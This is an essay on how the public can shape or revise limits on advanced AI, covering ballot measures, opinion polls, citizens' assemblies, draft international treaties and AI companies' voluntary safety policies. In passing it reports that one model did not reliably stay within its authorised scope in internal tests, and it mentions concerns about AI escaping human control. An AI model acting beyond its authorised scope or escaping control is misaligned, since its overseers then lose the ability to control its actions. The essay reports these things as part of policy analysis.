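A majority can use a direct vote to override a minority. *Minorities and Direct Legislation* (Hajnal, Gerber and Louch, 2002) found that, overall, Black, Latino and Asian American voters were on the winning side of California ballot measures almost as often as white voters. But Latino voters did noticeably worse on measures that targeted minorities.

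Local votes on data centers can help a group that is a minority nationally but a large part of its own town. Capital B reports that data centers are more likely to be in communities of colour. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought industrial pollution, nearly 80% of voters favoured restrictions. Local votes don't give the same help to a group that is also a minority in its own town, and a developer turned away from one town may move to another where residents are less able to organise a petition.

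The clearest evidence of harm comes from votes on individual people. Some Swiss towns used to let residents vote on each immigrant's application for citizenship. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019) found that approval rates rose by about 60% once elected politicians made the decisions. Unlike voters, politicians had to give reasons for a refusal, and a court could review them. A public vote on whether one named company may release its model would have the same weakness. That is a good reason to keep something like the Kansas distinction, which would let voters set a general rule for AI but leave officials to apply it and justify each decision.

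## Can citizens' assemblies and surveys show what the public has agreed to?

A ballot measure gives a clear answer because officials count the votes and one side wins. Some campaigners want a restriction on AI to depend on public opinion but do not specify how to measure it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms every human at nearly all mental tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. Lifting the ban would also require "strong public buy-in".

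The signatories come from very different political camps. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The institute's website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

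### What would count as buy-in?

The statement leaves open who would decide whether the public had bought in, which country's public counts, and how much support is "strong". Opinion polls, elections, referendums and citizens' assemblies could all be used to try to show buy-in, and they could easily give different results.

By default, the ban continues until both conditions hold, so neither scientists nor the public could lift it alone. But the signatories ask for public buy-in only to lift the ban, not to impose it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said of the companies' current work that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

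Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who signed the statement, collected the early arguments about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball thought that any real version of the ban would need a global organisation with dangerous powers. He particularly disliked a ban "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how research would continue under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but a law would need the definitions, because an official or court would eventually have to decide whether the public had bought in.

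A reader's comment under Mowshowitz's post is more relevant to buy-in. The reader asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met these conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, justifies a high standard by saying that the developers themselves think the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, but how high the standard should be still has to be specified.

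It is also unclear whose buy-in matters. *The perpetual technological cage*, by one of the signatories, calls for a global consensus because everyone would share the risks, but the organisers' evidence of public opinion comes from the United States.

### The organisers' poll

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. They read a similar description of "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of work. The firm asked how companies should develop each kind, and sorted people by whether they were "bought in" to development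 under current conditions.

| Group | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not bought in: never develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in: develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

(The firm's summary puts the bought-in share for expert-level AI at just under one in ten, which doesn't match its own detailed results.)

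Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes these survey results as "a clear mandate" for caution. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so his figure would include the roughly 11% who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes.

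The poll can also be used to test the condition for lifting the ban. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said "never" and 34% who said "only once it is safe". If scientists agreed that companies could build superintelligence safely, and the 34% kept their word, they and the 16% already in favour would make 50%. Adding the whole ambiguous group gives 66%, just short of two-thirds. A simple majority would be within reach, but a two-thirds requirement would need almost everyone outside the "never" group. People may change their minds, but whoever chose the threshold would have a lot of influence over whether the ban ever ended.

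### Regulation in general and one rule in particular

In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. At least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) must therefore have supported both, although a government can't slow development and pause it at the same time. People who work in AI were even less consistent, with 52% supporting unrestricted development though heavily regulated development was their most popular option.

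These respondents weren't necessarily confused, because people asked about one approach at a time can say yes to everything that sounds better than what they have. But a legislature has to choose. Suppose 70 voters out of 100 want AI regulation: 25 want audits, 25 want licences and 20 want a training limit, and each group thinks the other two ideas are useless. A pollster would find 70% support for regulation, but every specific bill would lose by at least 75 to 25.

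Public opinion isn't very divided, but support falls as proposals get more drastic. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled 2,444 US adults. About 70% favoured regulating AI the way the FDA regulates drugs, and 51% favoured pausing some AI research. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a similar gap in more recent polling, where nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent but agree much less on what to do or whom to trust with it.

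Pollsters can get closer to measuring consent by asking about actual rules. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before they answer. It surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The resulting paper, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes overwhelming support in both parties for three rules on AI that makes life-changing decisions, such as in healthcare or banking, and for two rules on deepfakes. The program's director, Steven Kull, said that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. A legislator could reasonably cite the survey in support of those five rules, but it would not help much in deciding whether to cap training runs.

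### The same question, before and after China

In an older survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that let the country develop AI as quickly as possible. At first, 19% did. When respondents were asked again after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% did.

Neither figure is the "true" one, because China's progress is a real consideration, and so are the risks another pollster might have mentioned. The reminder moved opinion by 14 points but did not produce a majority. A later poll reversed the trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

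A randomised experiment with 2,142 Americans gives firmer evidence that framing matters. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation among those who saw them. But wording sometimes makes little difference. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause, and support stayed between 58% and 61%.

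### What midterm voters meant

The exit polls of November 2026 might seem like better evidence of a mandate than a survey, because an election has consequences that a survey lacks. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. When asked about a new data center in their own community, 76% opposed it.

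The 56% total has circulated widely, but news reports describe the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centers, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* refers to "AI and data centers". If NBC asked about both together, the total doesn't show which voters fear superintelligence and which fear higher electricity bills.

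Calling an issue a major factor doesn't show how a voter ranks it, because the same person can say this about many issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that more than half of voters considered AI data centers a major factor, but about nine in ten said the same about government corruption. When voters had to pick a single issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

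Opposition to local data centers does seem to be linked to views of AI itself. CBS found that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good, and that those voters oppose local data centers more. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters gave Congress a mandate to address AI, but that it is still unclear what form this should take. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local ballot results as a reason for a national ban on data centers. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* objects that such a ban would harm innovation and involve the federal government in local land use. Voting for a local limit also doesn't necessarily mean supporting Sanders' ban. Voters in Perry, Ohio, for example, asked only for a financial guarantee.

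### How to ask people who have had time to think

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A typical one works like this:

1. Organisers write to, for example, 20,000 random addresses, and perhaps 800 people volunteer.
2. A second lottery picks 100 volunteers who together match the population by age, sex, region and education.
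3. Members spend several weekends hearing from experts and campaigners on different sides, and can question them.
4. They discuss the evidence in small groups with a neutral facilitator.
5. They draft recommendations and vote on them.

A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, is designed to measure opinion and doesn't require the group to agree on anything. Researchers survey a random sample, invite the respondents to a long weekend of briefings and discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. They often also survey a control group that stayed at home, to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that week's news.

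People's opinions can change a lot. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to return fell from about 80% to 40%, and Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from about 80% to 60%.

It's hard to guess whether deliberation would make the public more or less cautious about AI. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 79% of people who scored high on a quiz about AI's abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. That suggests learning more makes people more cautious, but people who described themselves as experts were unusually open to unrestricted development.

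Both methods have a weakness in step 1. People who give up several weekends to talk about AI probably differ from those who throw the letter away, and matching them by age and education won't fully correct for that. Even a perfect random sample of 100 members has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a 55 to 45 vote is weak evidence of what the whole public would have decided after the same discussion. Whoever chooses the speakers also has influence, and many of the best-informed speakers on frontier AI work for the companies that develop it.

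### Assemblies on AI so far

The European Commission ran one of the largest recent exercises. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries met three times over three months, ending in November 2026, and produced 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many topics, including social media, media literacy and crisis preparedness. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, but it has no duty to adopt any of them.

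Britain held public deliberative sessions on AI in healthcare for a national commission on how to regulate it. In June 2026 the medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), published the findings together with 760 responses to a call for evidence. Contributors strongly supported continued monitoring of AI tools after hospitals start using them, and wanted a balance between tight rules and getting useful tools to patients quickly. The commission's chair promised that the research would "directly influence" its recommendations. The sessions were closer to a real regulatory choice than the European panel was, but officials still decided what to do with the answers.

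Assemblies and panels have also met in Snohomish County, Washington, and in Utah, which Rose cites as models for bringing the public into AI policy. AI companies have held their own consultations, but Claudia Chwalisz, head of DemocracyNext, objects that the companies set the agenda and aren't bound by the results (speech summarised by demnext in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*). Her objection applies equally to a government that commissions a panel on its own policies.

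### A panel that ended a pause

Unlike any of these groups, a South Korean citizens' panel decided whether to keep a restriction, in this case on nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in had promised to abandon two partly built reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. In 2017 he suspended construction instead and agreed to follow the panel's verdict.

Organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500, of whom 471 completed the process. Participants studied materials for a month and then met for three days. At the start, 36.6% wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop it for good, and the rest were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to resume. Moon accepted the result even though it went against his promise, and construction restarted. The panel also voted, by 53%, to reduce the country's use of nuclear power, so its members could judge the two reactors separately from the wider policy.

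This panel is probably the best existing model for testing "strong public buy-in". It had to decide whether to end a real pause, its question was precise, and the president had committed in advance to follow the result. But its subject was easier, because engineers had decades of experience with reactors and nobody has any with superintelligence. The result also bound only Moon's government, and in 2022 his successor dropped the policy of reducing nuclear power.

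### Giving an assembly formal power

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues for giving ordinary people part of the decision-making authority over AI and some control of the agenda. There are several ways to do this without letting an assembly write the law.

The mildest way to give an assembly's recommendations force is to require the government, by a deadline, to accept each one or publish its reasons for refusing. The German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further. Since 2019 it has had a permanent council of residents, chosen by lottery, that picks subjects for new assemblies. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and justify any it rejects. A similar council for AI could have the power to trigger a review of a restriction, for example if training became much more efficient. That would help people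 who want a compute threshold lowered but can't get an agency to consider it.

An assembly could also meet before each renewal vote. If the June 2026 draft of the federal AI law had taken effect in January 2027, for example, Congress could have convened an assembly in early 2029, received its report that summer and voted in the autumn, before the audits and preemption expired. The assembly could have given separate verdicts on the audits and preemption, which would have made it harder for legislators to treat them as a package. Congress could still have ignored the report or let the law lapse without a vote.

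Frazier (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. Anyone who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit a constitution. Every two years, a new council could keep, amend or replace the previous choices.

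The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would help compile the training materials, assess the submissions and recommend an early review if AI changed quickly. It wouldn't choose the constitutions, but it would greatly influence what the council knew. A company could escape the council's decision by giving up the contracts, so the design doesn't suit a limit meant to stop every developer from doing something dangerous.

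The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes letting citizens' assemblies make decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to the few people who take part. Members may start out as a fair sample of the public, but after weeks of learning they no longer think like the rest of it. If a deliberative poll found 60% in favour of superintelligence, that would be evidence of what people might accept after reflection, but most people might still be against it. This is a strong argument against treating an assembly's approval as the public's buy-in, but a weaker one against letting an assembly force a review or a vote, since other people then make the final decision.

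### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland has the best-known record of combining citizens' assemblies with referendums. Its constitution can change only by referendum, and politicians had long avoided reopening the near-total ban on abortion that voters added in 1983. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, which spent five weekends on abortion. In the final ballots, 64% of members supported allowing abortion for any reason, a more liberal result than many politicians expected. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban with 66.4% in favour. An earlier convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians had led to the 2015 vote for same-sex marriage.

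However, the government stayed in control throughout. It had promised to answer the earlier convention's reports within four months, and it did reply to several, but this evidently didn't oblige it to act on them. It dropped a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, which the convention had recommended.

Voters don't always follow an assembly either. Another assembly recommended new constitutional wording on families and care in 2021. In March 2024, voters rejected the government's proposed amendments, with 67.7% against the one on families and 73.9% against the one on care. The care amendment was weaker than the assembly had asked for. Members wanted the state to be obliged to support carers, but the government's wording said only that it would "strive" to. The result doesn't show whether voters disliked the assembly's idea or the government's version of it.

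The Canadian province of British Columbia avoided that problem by promising in advance to put its assembly's own proposal to a referendum. In 2004, 160 residents designed a new voting system. The next year 57.7% of voters supported it, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

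## Can the public revise an international limit on AI?

A referendum or a citizens' assembly can lead a country to change its own laws, but no country can change a treaty alone. Diplomats usually negotiate in private, so the public often sees the text only when governments are ready to sign. By then, reopening one clause could undo the compromises on which the other clauses depend. Once the treaty is in force, amending it requires the consent of other states, whose governments answer to their own voters or are not elected at all.

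A country can usually leave an international agreement, but its departure may end the agreement for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, ended this way. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and two years later, under the treaty's terms, the limits lapsed for all five powers.

### A draft with two vetoes

Researchers have been drafting treaties to halt dangerous AI development since at least 2023, when Miotti and Wasil proposed a global moratorium in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would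 probably cause human extinction. They offer their draft as an example of what the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like.

Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Chip clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research that could make AI much more capable.

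An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would act by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections and handle the details.

| Matter | What the draft provides |
| --- | --- |
| Duration | Unlimited |
| Review | A conference every three years, open to all member states |
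| Thresholds | The technical body can change them, subject to a veto by any council member; the Director-General can make an urgent change alone for 30 days |
| Amendment | Consensus of the council; other states can only recommend changes |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised the country's supreme interests |
| Disputes | The accused state must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days; the council can then rule on whether it broke the agreement |

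Scher and colleagues want few vetoes so that the coalition can act quickly, but either Washington or Beijing could still stop the limit from keeping up with the technology. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year, which would make a fixed limit 27 times looser in the three years between review conferences. The research restrictions are meant to slow this decline. If they failed, the Director-General could lower the limit at once, but after 30 days either government could block the change.

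The same consensus rule makes the dispute procedure weak against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The articles on the council and on disputes don't require an accused member to abstain, so the council apparently couldn't find the United States in violation unless the United States agreed. The draft would still let any member state, including China, act alone on credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. The council would review an attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the council could veto a finding against itself.

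### Where parliaments and the public come in

National legislatures would have to pass any laws needed to punish banned research. Members of the public could report violations and receive protection from retaliation, including asylum. A state that attacked a data center would have to publish its reasons, and the Director-General could publish detailed test results if this seemed necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. These provisions would help people enforce or understand the agreement, but not change it.

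MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers all fifteen articles and mentions none on ratification, though governments would presumably add one before signing. Once the agreement was signed, a Brazilian who thought the limit too strict would have to persuade Brazil's government to recommend an amendment, and then the US and Chinese governments would both have to agree. Americans could at least vote out a president who refused, which Chinese citizens can't do with their leaders.

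Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need to have spent several years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project to build superintelligence. The suggested conditions don't include "strong public buy-in", which the Statement on Superintelligence also requires.

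Giving more countries a say doesn't necessarily make a treaty easier to change. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, proposes a council of 15 states and a yearly conference where every member state has one vote. The council could change a training threshold by majority, so no single government could block the change. Any state could propose an amendment to the treaty itself, but a single state's rejection would defeat it.

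### A pause that ends after five years

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would keep a similar limit on training, but under an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The member states would then decide whether to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

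The difference matters most in a deadlock. Under the MIRI draft, the limit continues if the United States wants to lift it and China doesn't. Under Finke's plan, the limit apparently ends unless the members agree on something else. A government that wants to resume training could therefore reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. As a possible remedy, Finke suggests letting the agreement of some members be enough.

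Finke also acknowledges that developers who expect the pause to end could spend the five years preparing for a rush, and that the deadline would attract lobbying. Governments might not be able to restore the limit later, because they could lose the ability to restrain AI at all, as Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*.

The end date would help voters, however. Most democracies hold a national election at least every five years, so their citizens could elect the government that decides on renewal. Under a treaty with no end date, they could make revision an election issue, but the new government wouldn't have to act on it.

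### The whaling moratorium

Members of the International Whaling Commission can change catch limits with a three-quarters majority of the votes cast for or against. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce all commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. The motion passed with one vote to spare. Under its terms, the commission was to carry out a comprehensive assessment by 1990 at the latest and then consider other limits.

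Scientists assessed several whale populations and developed a cautious way to calculate safe catches. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but wouldn't use it until members had also agreed on inspections and other rules, which they never did. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. Lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 they voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling.

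The promised review didn't change the default, so the whaling moratorium continued. That isn't necessarily a failure, since many governments and their voters had come to oppose whaling regardless of whale numbers. But it shows a problem with promising to lift a limit once scientists are satisfied. Some supporters may have other reasons for wanting the limit, and if lifting it takes a three-quarters vote, a minority can keep it in place.

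Some countries that opposed the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling avoided it. A member that objects to a new limit in time isn't bound by it, and Norway used this rule to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. Japan left in 2019. The moratorium still protects whales elsewhere, but a similar exception to a limit on superintelligence could defeat the limit's purpose.

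### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, commits five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament and all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Some countries didn't want to give up the option of acquiring them for ever, so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years. A majority of the member states would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

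In 1995 this gave the countries without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. Several of them wanted further fixed terms so that they could use it again, while the nuclear powers wanted the treaty to be permanent. More than 100 of the 178 members sponsored a resolution for indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons got disarmament goals, stronger reviews and a resolution on the Middle East. National parliaments didn't have to approve the extension, because the original treaty had authorised the conference to decide how long it would last.

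Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still review it every five years, but the reviews normally work by consensus and can't amend it. The 2005, 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, and in 2022 Russia alone blocked one. Amending the treaty takes a majority of all members, including all five nuclear powers, and has never happened. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

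The expiry date gave the weaker countries leverage once, and they traded it for promises without a deadline. Scher and colleagues cite these conferences, which take place every five years, as a precedent for the reviews they propose holding every three years. More frequent reviews would give critics more chances to speak, but the council still wouldn't have to change anything.

### The ban on mining in Antarctica

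A protocol signed in Madrid in 1991 bans mining in Antarctica, except for scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although people sometimes say it ends in 2048. Until 2048, changing it takes the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs. After that, any of them can call a conference to review it.

The conference could adopt a change by a majority of the member states, if the majority included three-quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. But the change would take effect only if three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones, so each of those 26 would still have a veto. The ban would also have to stay until binding rules on mining were in force.

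The United States refused to sign the Antarctic mining ban until it included a way to withdraw. If a conference adopts a change to the ban and the change hasn't taken effect within three years, a country can announce its withdrawal and leave two years later. A government that wanted the change would have to wait at least five years after the vote to leave. That delay might be tolerable for mining, but five years could cover several generations of AI models.

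The public had more influence before the Antarctic mining ban existed. In 1988 governments completed a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but it couldn't take effect unless the countries that claim Antarctic territory, including Australia and France, ratified it. Environmental groups campaigned against it, and the French explorer Jacques Cousteau gathered more than a million signatures. In 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify the convention and called for a ban instead. They gave up little, because nobody was ready to mine there, whereas companies would press for changes to an AI limit from the first day.

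### What a country can decide for itself

Blocking ratification is the most effective way for citizens to contest a treaty, because their government hasn't yet committed the country to it. Governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret, and many Europeans protested that it would lead to surveillance of the internet. In 2012 the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and it never took effect.

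In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 senators can always block one. A president can sometimes avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did when the country joined the Paris climate agreement. Some countries let their voters decide whether to ratify a treaty. A country that refuses may win concessions, but it can't rewrite the treaty by itself. In 2008, 53.4% of Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, which changed how the EU works. EU leaders offered Ireland guarantees on matters such as tax and neutrality but did not change the text, and 67.1% of Irish voters approved the treaty in 2009.

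After a treaty is ratified, a legislature can still change the domestic laws that carry it out. Congress could put an expiry date on a law that limits AI training under the treaty. But if the law lapsed, American companies could legally train models that the treaty bans, while the United States was still bound to stop them. Other countries could then accuse the United States of breaking the treaty.

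A scheduled vote on whether to stay in an agreement would avoid an accidental breach. When Congress approved American membership of the World Trade Organization in 1994, it let its own members force a vote every five years on withdrawing that approval. The House voted to stay by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Membership continued by default, so nobody could end it by stalling.

Congress can also control how the president uses an international veto. Under a 1945 law, the US can't accept an amendment to the International Monetary Fund's charter without Congress's approval. In 2010 the fund's members agreed on reforms that gave more votes to emerging economies, but the reforms needed American consent and Congress didn't approve them until 2015. A similar law could let a president agree immediately to a lower training threshold but require Congress to approve a higher one. This would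 give American voters more influence over the MIRI draft, but not voters in countries outside the council.

Leaving a treaty is often easier than joining one. The US Constitution doesn't specify who can withdraw from a treaty, and presidents have done it alone. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. In 2002, 32 members of the House sued over George W. Bush's withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences, and they lost too. Congress has since forbidden presidents to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on this restriction.

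Courts elsewhere have given parliaments more control over leaving treaties. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court held that ministers needed Parliament's authority to start leaving the EU, and a South African court ruled that the government couldn't leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. A country joining an AI agreement could use its ratification law to require the legislature's approval for withdrawal, so that one leader couldn't end a limit the legislature had approved.

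### How easy should it be to leave?

If a country can't leave a treaty, its voters can elect a government that opposes the treaty and still have to live under it. But each country accepts a limit on AI partly because it expects its rivals to do the same. Suppose the United States and China stop training advanced AI and would each need six months to restart. If China could leave on four months' notice, it could prepare in secret, announce its departure and get a two-month head start. The United States would then have reason to prepare secretly as well, or to leave first. With 12 months' notice, the United States would have time to respond.

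Finke nevertheless recommends a notice period of four months. Governments may change their assessment of AI faster than they do in other fields, and a government with no legal way to withdraw may refuse to join or may break the agreement. Finke is particularly concerned about a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might respond too late. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause at all.

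Scher and colleagues would make leaving far less attractive. During the 12 months, a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face military action afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Americans would keep the formal right to withdraw, but if they elected a president to do so, the country would end up with less AI hardware than it had as a member and couldn't resume training.

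If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, making a treaty hard to leave is defensible, because self-government doesn't give one country's voters the right to endanger everyone else. But if MIRI is wrong, people everywhere could be stuck with a harmful limit until two governments agreed to lift it. Neither side can be sure in advance, so such a treaty needs a realistic way for its members to change it.

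Countries that cannot get a limit changed may leave the agreement. Japan tried for decades to get the whaling moratorium lifted, lost a vote in 2018, and announced about three months later that it was leaving the whaling commission. The MIRI draft could reduce the pressure to leave by requiring the council to vote publicly on amendments at the conference held every three years and to explain any refusal. Parliaments could then debate the proposals before each conference and instruct their governments how to vote.

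## What can the public do about limits that AI companies set for themselves?

No treaty limited frontier AI in 2026, but AI companies restricted their own models several times. In September OpenAI said in a post called *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

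Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as technology companies and banks, and added about 150 organisations in June (Fortune, 2026). In August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After listing its shares in the autumn, it moved the start of training for its next models from November to January. The details in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) concern pre-training, the first stage of building a model, although the article describes the change as a delayed release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer.

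Some of these decisions affected the public more than most laws on AI did. But a security researcher who wanted Astra's full abilities could not request a hearing, and neither could someone who thought 150 was too many organisations to add.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Since 2023, Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. It used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. They also found a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

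Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of its stricter plans into recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a model that could greatly accelerate research if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. The first promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic judges the evidence in both cases.

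Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The policy commits the company to publishing each new version no later than the day it takes effect. Anthropic published version 3.0 and the reasons for it on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object first.

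Anthropic gave users of its Claude models more warning about a much smaller matter than the end of its pause pledge. In October it announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards the models, and the ban took effect on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). Users need notice of rules they have to follow, but people outside the company had a stronger interest in knowing that a pledge meant to protect them was about to end.

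### Was the change justified?

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests of dangerous abilities had often been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. One company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and the research organisation RAND had called its highest security standard "currently not possible".

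The main argument against pausing was that if a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Suppose a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 4, for a total of 5. A pause removes the 1 point. It makes the world more dangerous if the rivals take the lead and their share rises to 6, but it helps if their share rises only to 4.5. Nobody can measure these numbers, so the argument depends on a company's guess about its rivals, and the company profits from guessing that a pause would backfire.

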